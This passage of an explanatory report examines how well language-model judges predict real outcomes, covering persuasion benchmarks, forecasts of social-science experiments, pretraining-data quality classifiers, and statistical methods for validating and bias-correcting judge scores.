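where the gap is the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for persuasive and unpersuasive replies. GPT-5.5's measured gap was 17.8 points. If 30% of the unmarked replies had persuaded the poster, its true gap would be 17.8/0.7, or about 25 points. That corresponds to an accuracy of 63% on an even mix of persuasive and unpersuasive replies, instead of 59%.

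Missing deltas can't account for most of the errors, because a perfect judge would score as low as 59% on these labels only if 82% of the unmarked replies had persuaded the poster.

### Which model is the most persuasive?

AI companies try to measure how persuasive their models are, partly because a persuasive model could manipulate people. Testing this on people is slow, and it would be unethical for some kinds of manipulation, so many tests have the model try to persuade another language model or have a judge score its arguments.

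Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published tests of this kind and ran them on the same 15 models. In one, the model tries to get a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist asking for money. In a third, it rewrites a text, and a scorer trained on human comparisons rates the result for persuasiveness.

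Eight of the nine tests gave repeatable results. If these eight all measured the same ability, they should have ranked the models in much the same order, but the average rank correlation between pairs of them was only 0.25. It was 0.35 among the ten smaller models and 0.00 among the five most advanced, which regulators worry about most. Correcting for random error raised the overall average only to 0.29.

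Part of the disagreement comes from models refusing some of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 was in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and in the bottom two on all three tests of manipulation. One of those three involved tricking another model into saying a secret word, and Fable 5.1 refused every time. Excluding refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34.

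Some refusals are harder to spot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored low on a test that asked for a paragraph supporting a false claim, because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A model can therefore score low because it is unwilling to deceive, even if it would be good at it.

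A model's general ability also affects its ranking. The five tests of honest persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other, but most of them also ranked the models similarly to two standard tests of knowledge and instruction-following. After Dementaviciute and colleagues controlled for general ability, the average correlation among all eight tests fell from 0.25 to 0.15.

Only one of the nine tests allowed a comparison between a judge and people. It asks which of two explanations is more persuasive, and GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts 77% of the time (kappa 0.62). But those people were rating persuasiveness, so the agreement is about a proxy for a model's effect on people. The study shows that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, predicts that effect.

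### Predicting the average result of an experiment

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. The effect of a text is the difference between the groups' average answers.

The psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar led the largest test of whether a model can predict these effects, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026). Her team collected 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate a representative sample's answers to each version of the text, then compared the simulated answers between versions, as the original researchers had done with the real ones.

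The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The correlation stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, so it was not due only to memorized results.

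However, the predicted effects were consistently too large, which a correlation doesn't reveal. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12. The correlation is 1, but R² is −6, far worse than predicting the average effect every time. The model would help a campaign choose a message, but it would be a bad guide to whether the campaign was worth paying for. If the exaggeration is consistent, researchers can use past experiments to estimate how much to shrink the predictions.

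Accuracy was also lower on a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies that each tested many treatments at once, with 606 effects in all. One possible reason is that the treatments in a megastudy are usually meant to change the same outcome. Across 70 unrelated experiments, a model can predict well partly from which topics and questions tend to produce large effects, but that doesn't help it rank treatments for the same outcome. Panels of experts did about equally well on the megastudies, so the task seems to be hard for people too.

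Smaller studies have found similar results. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

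Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life rather than how they answer a survey. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had a model choose the result from a set of options, and it was right about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) notes that the model did worse on studies of gender and on studies outside Western countries.

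Models are also worse at reproducing effects that depend on a second factor, as when a message works only if it comes from a friend. *The AI interviewer*, a paper on automated interviews, summarises a project that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of those that depended on a second factor.

### Why averages are easier to predict

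A reader's response to an argument depends on the reader's beliefs, experience and mood as well as on the argument. Averaging over a large group cancels out many of these personal differences, leaving mostly the effect of the argument. Predicting the average response requires no information about the individual readers.

Suppose that readers rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Some arguments are better than others, and their true average effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Individual responses to the same argument vary more, with a standard deviation of 1 point. A perfect judge knows every argument's true average effect. Its correlation with the measured results of n readers per argument is

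r = √(0.2² / (0.2² + 1²/n))

| Readers per argument | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

With these invented numbers, the same judge can look useless or excellent depending on how many people read each argument. On ChangeMyView, one person decides whether a reply gets a delta, while the 70 survey experiments averaged about 1,700 participants each.

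In an early study, *Measuring model persuasiveness* (2024), Anthropic asked people to rate their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rate the claim again. Anthropic also tried replacing the readers with models, but the models' scores "did not correlate well" with the human results. Anthropic suggested that models might favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires.

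Noise in the human results is another possible reason. Only three people read each argument, and most of their ratings moved by one point or not at all. With the spread assumed above, even a perfect judge's scores would correlate at only 0.33 with the results for single arguments. Anthropic published no figure for the correlation, so the result is weak evidence about how well those models judged the arguments.

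A small experiment in *Ψ-Bench* shows a similar contrast between averages and individual cases. Five people wrote descriptions of themselves and held 50 conversations with a model that tried to change their views. A second model then used the descriptions to play each person in conversations on the same topics. The judge's average score for persuasive effect was 4.94 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones. But the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, compared conversation by conversation, was only 0.45.

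Simulated people can also give believable answers without reacting to an argument as real people would. A model might correctly predict that 52% of people support a tax and still be wrong about how much a leaflet would change that figure. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this objection to studies that check only whether simulated answers look realistic.

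Some researchers try to predict individuals with "digital twins", models meant to answer as a specific person would, using information about them. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which the twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they modelled. Training on past outcomes may help, as it did for research ideas. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained models on individual participants' answers from 210 past experiments, and the models became better at simulating new experiments.

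## Training text scored for quality

A language model learns from billions of web pages, and the outcome for each page is its effect on the finished model. Measuring that effect would require training the model twice, with and without the page. Researchers instead use scores to select many pages at once, then test the resulting model. A score can be useful here even if it is often wrong about individual pages, as with predictions of readers' average response to an argument.

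Most of this work concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. The training text comes mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that is full of advertisements, menus and spam. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### From a judge's ratings to a trained model

A large language model is too slow to rate the whole web. Developers have it rate a sample, then train a much smaller program, called a classifier, to imitate the ratings. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, built such a system, JQL, for 35 European languages:

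1. Fifteen people rated 511 English web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Translation software then put the pages into the other languages.
2. Ali and colleagues picked three judges whose rankings matched the human ratings well, and had them rate 14 million pages.
3. They trained a small classifier on each judge's ratings. The classifiers can score about 11,000 pages a minute on one chip, so a billion pages would take that chip about two months.
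4. They kept a page only if all three classifiers ranked it high enough.
5. They trained models on the selected text and on text chosen in another way, and compared the models' test results.

The judges used the 0–5 scale differently, with Google's Gemma giving higher ratings than Meta's Llama. But the classifiers trained on their ratings ranked pages in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.87. JQL therefore keeps a set percentage of pages instead of every page above a fixed score.

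### Evidence that filtering helps

Finally, Ali and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models in 13 languages, on 27 billion tokens each, or 14 billion where text was scarcer. They compared JQL's selections with text from FineWeb2, a public collection filtered by fixed rules to remove bad pages. When JQL kept only pages that every classifier placed in its top 40%, it kept 4.8% more text than the rules did, and models trained on that text did 4.6% better. With the top 30%, it kept 15.8% less text and the models did 7.2% better. These performance gains are relative increases in the probability a model gives to correct answers, so 7.2% would raise a probability of 0.30 to about 0.32.

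Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, tested different quality cut-offs for training text while building ELMOD, a German model small enough to run on a phone. A judge rated 1.4 million pages from 0 to 5, and a classifier learned to predict the ratings. They then trained models with 2.7 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Removing the 53% of the text that scored below 1 made no difference to the German test results. Removing everything below 2 improved them, but raising the cut-off to 3 brought no further gain. The paper shows these results only in a chart, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

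Gold and colleagues also trained a model on text that their rule-based filters had thrown out. That model did worst of all but still improved during training, so it learned something even from rejected text. The filters did not use the judge's ratings, so this is not direct evidence about pages the judge rated low. The first cut-off is better evidence about those pages, because including them did no visible harm.

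Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens. The table gives their average accuracy across a range of tests:

| Language | No classifier | Classifier for that language, top 10% | Multilingual classifier, top 10% | Multilingual classifier, top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
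| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| French | 39.5% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 42.1% |
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% | – |

Changing only the random sample used to train the classifier shifted average accuracy by 0.3 points in Arabic and 0.8 in French. The gains of 1 to 2 points over text chosen without a classifier are therefore probably real, but the differences between classifiers are less certain.

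The classifiers in this study learned to tell curated text, such as exam questions and encyclopedia answers, from random web pages, without using a judge's ratings. This seems to work about as well as learning from a judge. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared multilingual versions of both kinds of classifier and found only modest differences between the resulting models. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in English, in which a simple classifier trained on hand-picked examples beat scoring by a language model. So the evidence that filtering helps is stronger than the evidence that it requires a judge.

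### A weak score can improve a large collection

A filter can work even if its scores are a poor guide to single pages. Suppose the scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with the pages' true values, and both follow a bell curve. The higher-scoring of two random pages would be the more valuable one just 56% of the time, and about 36% of the pages in the top-scoring tenth would be worse than the average page.

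But scores in the top-scoring tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the value of those pages averages 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. Chance differences between pages average out over millions of pages, so the filtered set is almost certain to have about this advantage.

Turki and colleagues report on two classifiers that ranked French pages differently but selected text that produced similar models. One classifier was trained on French text, and the other was trained on five related languages but no French. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.71, well below the 0.87 between JQL's classifiers. The models trained on their selections scored 40.9% and 40.6%, a difference smaller than the noise.

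Style also affects the score of a single page. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while keeping the information the same. The average score from the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used English collection, rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the pages scored 2 or less in their original form but passed a cut-off of 3 after the rewrite.

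They treat this as a flaw that lets poor content through, but they didn't train any models on the rewritten pages. In a similar experiment, Gold and colleagues took German pages that scored between 1.5 and 2 and had a model rewrite them as textbook passages or blog posts. A model trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on pages that had originally scored above 2 or 3. The rewriting also cut repetition, so it changed more than style. Still, an edit that looks cosmetic to a human reader may change how much a model learns from a page.

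### When higher-rated text trains a worse model

Strict filtering can leave so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages many times. Turki and colleagues saw signs of this problem in Arabic, where they had less text to start with. Accuracy was 37.6% when they kept the top 56% of the text, and 37.0% when they kept only the top 10% and repeated it ten times to make up the amount.

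Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took this much further. They started with 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The strictest kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. With little computing power, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. (The main measure was how well they predicted the words of other texts, two thirds of it educational or textbook-like.)

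Mohri and colleagues also added web pages with the words in random order, which any judge would presumably rate at or near zero. These pages harmed a tiny model, but most of the amounts tested eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model. They suggest that a model still learns from such pages which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now, because the experiment made text far scarcer than it is on the real web, where keeping 1% of Common Crawl still leaves trillions of tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using all of Common Crawl could become the best choice when training a model takes about 10³⁰ calculations. For comparison, the 500 models in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* each took between 10¹⁹ and 10²².

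Loss of variety can matter even before any text repeats. In that same study, the best share of text to keep rose with the amount of computation, from the top 3% at 10²⁰ calculations to the top 30% at 10²³, so a page at the 80th percentile would be worth removing at the smaller budget but keeping at the larger one. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), models trained only on the top-rated tier got worse beyond about 10²¹ calculations, while adding lower tiers helped. All the text in that experiment had quality labels, which may have helped the models use the weaker pages.

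Quality scores can also fail when they don't match the target task. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise pages resembling different "good" reference sets, then tested models trained on the selected pages on school science questions. For four reference sets, stricter selection generally raised accuracy. For a fifth, made up of maths pages, accuracy fell when selection became too strict, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

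They also explain why such classifiers don't simply find text like the reference set. An ideal classifier gives a page the score

score = g / (g + w)

where g is how common that kind of page is in the good set and w is how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind makes up 10% of both. It scores 0.5. Another makes up 1% of the good set but only 0.1% of the web, and it scores 0.01/0.011, or 0.91. The classifier prefers the second kind, although the first is ten times as common in the good set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text.

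In one test, a model trained on text filtered this way scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the good set itself. But the good set was less strictly selected. To make it large enough, it included the top 20% of web text from an earlier round of filtering, while the filtered text was the top 1% from a second round.

### Value that depends on the rest of the collection

The example with a correlation of 0.2 treated each page's value as fixed. In fact it depends on what else the model reads:

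value of a page = performance with the collection and the page − performance with the collection alone

A judge that reads one page at a time has no basis for scoring two identical copies of a page differently, even though the second adds almost nothing once the first is in the collection. Developers usually remove duplicates in a separate step, as Gold and colleagues did before scoring any pages.

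Whole subjects can disappear in the same way. Suppose the telephone company has 10,000 pages about routers for training a support model, which a judge rates 9, and 50 about billing, which it rates 6. If the company keeps the top half, it loses all the billing pages. Each rating might be fair, but another router page would teach the model very little, and those 50 pages were the only ones on billing. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the FineWeb-Edu classifier favours some subjects, such as science, so the usual cut-offs over-represent them.

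The value of a page also depends on what the model is for. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* scored pages on their similarity to examples from chosen tests. Models trained on the selected text performed as well as models trained on text from a strong general filter, with less than half the computing power. But models lost some of their broader abilities when the examples came from the standard tests used to evaluate them.

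### Scoring whole datasets in advance

A score for a whole dataset can reflect its variety and its fit to the task. In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 18 scores on datasets for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples such as questions and answers). For each subject, they fine-tuned three models on each of 8 to 14 public datasets, then correlated the datasets' scores with the models' test results.

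The best score overall was their own, the Distributional Alignment Score (DAS). It measures how far a dataset is from a trusted reference set for the subject. A program turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates the similarity between pairs of texts. Then

distance² = average similarity within the dataset + average similarity within the reference set − 2 × average similarity between the two

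If the average within each set is 0.6 and the average between the sets is 0.5, the squared distance is 0.2. It rises to 1.0 if the average between the sets is only 0.1. DAS is the negative of the distance, so closer datasets score higher.

The table compares the strength of its correlations, ignoring their direction, with those of two scores that rate texts one at a time and average the ratings:

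| Subject | DAS | Required expertise | FineWeb-Edu classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Medicine | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Law | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Finance | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

For many of the scores, a higher score did not reliably mean better results. In law, for example, the FineWeb-Edu classifier's correlation with results had one sign for two of the models and the opposite sign for the third. A developer who used that score to choose data would have picked worse data for at least one model.

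The high correlations for DAS may partly reflect an easy task. Liang and colleagues deliberately mixed datasets on the subject with datasets on other things, and knowing which datasets are about maths makes it much easier to predict which will improve maths results. In medicine, only one of the eight datasets was medical, so that one dataset could produce most of the 0.77 correlation. They attribute the weak results in law and finance to the same imbalance. The study doesn't show whether DAS can rank several good datasets on the same subject, which developers are more likely to need.

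Liang and colleagues also had language models and agents write new training questions from textbooks, and added them to a general set of instructions. In science, the questions from all twelve methods made both tested models worse. They argue that ordinary quality scores would have missed this, although they don't report such scores for the generated questions.

The finance results show that a dataset's value also depends on the model trained on it. Adding questions that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote directly from finance textbooks lowered Qwen2.5-7B's finance score from 57.8 to 44.4. The same method raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 15.1 to 28.4, perhaps because Llama started so low that almost any training on finance questions would help.

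## How to validate a judge against outcomes

A judge that predicts outcomes well for one kind of artefact may fail on another, so a developer can't rely on someone else's test. They have to score a sample of their own artefacts, put those artefacts to use and compare the scores with what happened. A sound test has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the score will serve.
2. Choose an outcome that the judge did not help to grade.
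3. Sample artefacts as they occur in use, including ones the judge would reject.
4. Repeat some runs to measure the noise.
5. Fix the analysis in advance and hold out data for the final test.
6. Compare the judge with cheap baselines, such as the length of the artefact.

### Match the measure to the decision

If the telephone company wants to publish the best of four drafts of a help page, the judge only has to rank them, and it doesn't matter if all its scores are too high. If the company instead wants to know what share of its pages work, a judge whose scores are too high will overestimate that share even if it ranks every page correctly.

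| Use of the score | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several artefacts for one task | Gain over a random pick, as a share of the largest possible gain |
| Accepting or rejecting single artefacts | Sensitivity and specificity, combined with the expected base rate |
| Deciding whether an artefact is worth its cost | Size of the forecast errors |
| Comparing two systems on average | Whether the judge's average error is the same for both |
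| Rewarding a model in training | Calibration across tasks, checked again as training goes on |

A single correlation across all artefacts is a poor guide to the first of these uses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) took 5,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, with four answers to each from versions of Meta's Llama. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and across all the answers its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with a set of reference scores. Landesberg then subtracted each question's average from both sets of scores, leaving only the differences between answers to the same question, and the correlation fell to 0.27.

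The two correlations differ because some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from every model. Differences between questions made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's. A judge that recognises hard questions therefore gets a respectable overall correlation, but recognising them doesn't help anyone choose among four answers to the same question.

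Landesberg measured the value of the judge's choices as

share of gain captured = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

where each term is an average reference score. The judge captured 21% of the available gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for choosing among experiments, the share captured would equal the within-question correlation, or 27%. Ties probably explain much of why the actual share was lower. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same question tied. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, picking one at random yields 0.74 on average.

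Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the questions:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within questions | Share of gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The share captured is close to the within-question correlation for every judge, and the overall correlation is always higher than both.

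Asking for comparisons instead of scores can reduce ties, but it doesn't always improve the choice. When the judge chose between two answers, direct comparison cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the gain it captured from 21% to 61%. A few of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates both shares. When the judge chose among four answers, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini captured 12% of the gain by comparing and 26% by scoring, and GPT-5 captured 69% and 80%, though these tests used only 100 and 40 questions, respectively. Developers should therefore validate the exact selection procedure they plan to use.

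### Choose an independent outcome

The outcome should come from using the artefact, for example from test results, sales or whether customers got their router working. If a language model grades the outcome, it and the judge may make the same mistakes, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

Landesberg's reference scores are not a measured outcome either. They appear to come from an earlier project, *Causal Judge Evaluation*, in which Landesberg and Narayan (2025) produced them with GPT-5. Landesberg reports using the same version of GPT-5 as the main judge in the later paper, which would mean comparing GPT-5 with itself. It would then be hard to explain why the correlation was only 0.47 when GPT-5.2 reached 0.87. One of the two descriptions is probably wrong, so the 21% can't be reliably attributed to GPT-5. The difference between overall and within-question correlation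 doesn't depend on which model was used.

Averaging several judges does not replace outcome data. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, note that judges often make the same errors, such as favouring long answers, and that averaging preserves or even amplifies them. Their method tries to separate quality from shared biases without any labels, and it reduced error by up to 26.8% on 12 benchmarks. But its simplest version assumes that quality is the strongest shared influence on the judges' scores. Where that may be false, they suggest checking against a small set of human ratings.

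### Sample what the judge would reject

A company that publishes only the pages its judge likes never learns whether the rejected pages would have worked. It can calculate what share of accepted pages work, but not the judge's sensitivity or specificity. The narrower range of scores also lowers the correlation between scores and outcomes, as it may have done for skill files.

Testing every rejected page may cost too much. The company can test a random sample instead, as long as it records the sampling rate and weights the results accordingly. Suppose the judge accepts 200 pages and rejects 800. The company tests 100 of the accepted pages, and 60 work. It also tests 40 of the rejected pages, and 10 work.

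| | Accepted | Rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working pages in the test | 60 | 10 | 60/70 = 86% |
| Estimated working pages in total | 120 | 200 | 120/320 = 38% |

Each accepted page in the test stands for 2 pages, and each rejected page stands for 20. The judge misses more than 60% of the working pages after this weighting, though it seems to find most of them if the weights are left out.

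Artefacts that are too easy to tell apart also inflate the results. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each question, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of gain captured rose from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at ranking the other four answers. A developer who will use a judge to choose among similar drafts should test it on similar drafts.

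The sample also has to be large enough. When the true correlation is near zero, the 95% margin of error is roughly 2/√n for n artefacts, or about 0.25 for 62 artefacts and 0.10 for 400. Artefacts made for the same task often succeed or fail together, so 400 artefacts from 20 tasks give less information than 400 from separate tasks.

### How noise lowers a correlation

An agent may succeed with a skill file on one run and fail on the next. As with single readers' responses to an argument, this noise lowers the correlation between scores and outcomes:

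observed r = true r × √(reliability of the outcome)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in measured outcomes that comes from real differences between artefacts. Random noise in the outcomes is unrelated to the judge's scores, so it doesn't change the covariance between the two. But it increases the standard deviation of the outcomes, which lowers the correlation because correlation is covariance divided by the standard deviations of both scores and outcomes. If only a quarter of the variance is real, the standard deviation of the outcomes is twice what it would be without noise, and the correlation is half as large.

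Suppose the true success rates of a set of skill files average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and each run either passes or fails. These are the correlations to expect for a judge whose true correlation is 0.60:

| Runs per file | Reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

To estimate the reliability of the outcome measurements, the developer can measure every artefact twice, with the same number of runs each time, and correlate the two sets of results. Dividing the observed correlation between judge scores and outcomes by the square root of this reliability estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the outcomes. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so the correction doesn't make up for a small sample.

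Correcting for noise in the measured outcomes won't make a near-zero correlation strong. The NVIDIA team found a correlation of −0.027 between judge scores and lift for skill files. Even if only a quarter of the variance in lift was real and the rest was noise, the corrected correlation would be only about −0.05.

Noise in the judge will also affect its verdicts in use, so the developer should leave it in the validation result, or reduce it by averaging several runs of the judge and then validate the average. Repeating the same prompt shows only how much the judge varies by chance. To learn how much the verdicts depend on the wording of the instructions, the developer has to vary the wording.

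A judge's reliability figure can also depend more on the artefacts than on the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard measure of how consistently the items rank the answers was 0.52 for both Haiku's marks and the correct marks, which contain no errors. In simulations that held Haiku's error rate fixed, the measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

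Zhu recommends reporting error rates against correct labels. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite.

### Fix the analysis and hold out data

Before looking at the outcomes, the developer should write down the measure, the pass mark and how to count unusable verdicts. How these verdicts are counted can change the result a lot. Zhu could not read Haiku's output for 30 of 210 answers. With a pass mark of five items, Haiku made the right decision on 92.8% of the answers it scored. If unreadable output counts as an error, that falls to 79.5% of all the answers.

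Trying many versions of a judge and reporting the best one also exaggerates its quality. Suppose a developer tests ten rubrics on 50 artefacts and none of the rubrics predicts outcomes. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will still have a correlation with outcomes of about 0.22 on average, by chance. The developer should choose the rubric on one set of artefacts and measure its validity on another, preferably with different tasks.

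Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that many tools rarely separate the data for adjusting a judge from the data for validating it, which makes it easy to validate a judge on the same data used to adjust it. The pass mark needs the same care because, according to *Dear Algo*, a guarantee about future decisions requires a fixed procedure for choosing it.

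### Compare the judge with something cheap

A high correlation doesn't prove that a language model was needed. Zhu built the science answers so that surface features would be weak clues, yet the number of sentences alone correlated at 0.63 with the correct total. Haiku reached 0.92, a large improvement over counting sentences, but a judge that reached 0.65 on the same answers would have been barely better than the count.

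Other useful baselines are the average result for the task, the result of the most similar past artefact and a small classifier trained on past outcomes. To measure what the judge adds, the developer can forecast outcomes from the baseline alone, then from the baseline and the judge's score together, and calculate the increase in R² on the held-out data.

### Correcting a biased pass rate

A judge that agrees closely with people can still produce misleading comparisons of average grades. Arawjo describes a typical study in which a researcher compares three writing tools, has a judge grade 1,000 participants' essays, reports a kappa of 0.7 with human graders and runs significance tests on the judge's grades. If the judge slightly favours a style that one tool encourages, the tests can show a difference in essay quality that doesn't exist.

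For many measures of agreement, the risk of such false findings in Arawjo's simulations was highest when agreement was almost perfect. One likely reason is that a noisy judge's noise hides its bias, while a small bias in a more precise judge produces a small difference that looks statistically certain.

For a judge that passes or fails each artefact, a developer can correct the bias with a formula from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true share of good artefacts, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. The judge passes a share s of the good artefacts and a share 1 − c of the bad ones, so

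observed pass rate = θ × s + (1 − θ) × (1 − c)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed pass rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, shows that the correction for a judge's errors can be large. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils, and the same models then judged it. They accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

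If a judge at those limits, with s = 0.96 and c = 0.25, passes 85% of artefacts, the formula gives the share of all artefacts that are good as (0.85 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.10/0.21, or about 48%.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. This judge would pass 75% of the artefacts if they were all bad and 96% if they were all good, so the pass rate rises by only 21 points as the true rate goes from 0% to 100%. Correcting the pass rate therefore multiplies any error in it by 1/0.21, or nearly five. With 1,000 judged artefacts, the standard error grows from 1.1 points to 5.4.

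Small errors in the judge's measured accuracy can also change the estimate substantially. If the specificity were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the same pass rate would imply a true rate of 31%, and at 0.30, 58%. A developer who has measured specificity on only a few dozen bad artefacts can't tell these cases apart.

AICET found that a majority vote among all fourteen judges didn't help much, with errors of up to 14.8% in estimating a model's quality. Treating feedback as invalid when at least four judges rejected it cut the largest error to 2.8%. Modelling each judge's bias, using human labels for five of the models, cut it to 1.2%, but the labels took about 200 hours of work.

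### Combining many scores with a few outcomes

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of measured outcomes to correct the bias in a judge's average score. The developer averages the judge's scores over thousands of artefacts, then adds the mean error (outcome minus score) found on a random sample with measured outcomes. Averaging only the measured outcomes would also give an unbiased estimate, but an imprecise one because there are so few of them.

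Suppose the telephone company's judge reads 10,000 support chats and gives each a probability that the customer's problem was solved. The average is 0.80. The company then phones 200 randomly chosen customers, and 62% of them say it was solved. The judge's average for those 200 chats is 0.81, so the mean error is 0.62 − 0.81 = −0.19. The corrected estimate for all the chats is 0.80 − 0.19 = 0.61.

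This works no matter how biased the judge is, because the mean error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the mean error overall. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label individual documents but the quality metric applies to the whole list.

A poor judge costs precision instead. Rearranging the calculation and adding a weight w shows how much:

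estimate = average outcome in the sample + w × (average score overall − average score in the sample)

With w = 1, this is the calculation above, and with w = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends on the correlation r between scores and outcomes:

1. Suppose the judge has scored so many artefacts that their average score is known almost exactly. The remaining uncertainty then comes from the n artefacts with outcomes.
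2. The variance of the estimate is the variance of (outcome − w × score), divided by n.
3. This is smallest when w equals r times the standard deviation of the outcomes divided by that of the scores. In other words, w is the slope of the best-fitting line for forecasting outcomes from scores.
4. At that weight, the score accounts for a share r² of the variance in outcomes, which leaves a variance of (1 − r²) × (variance of the outcomes) / n.
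5. The estimate is therefore as precise as one from n / (1 − r²) outcomes without a judge.

| Correlation | Increase in effective sample | What 200 outcomes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1.08 times | 216 |
| 0.47 | 1.28 times | 257 |
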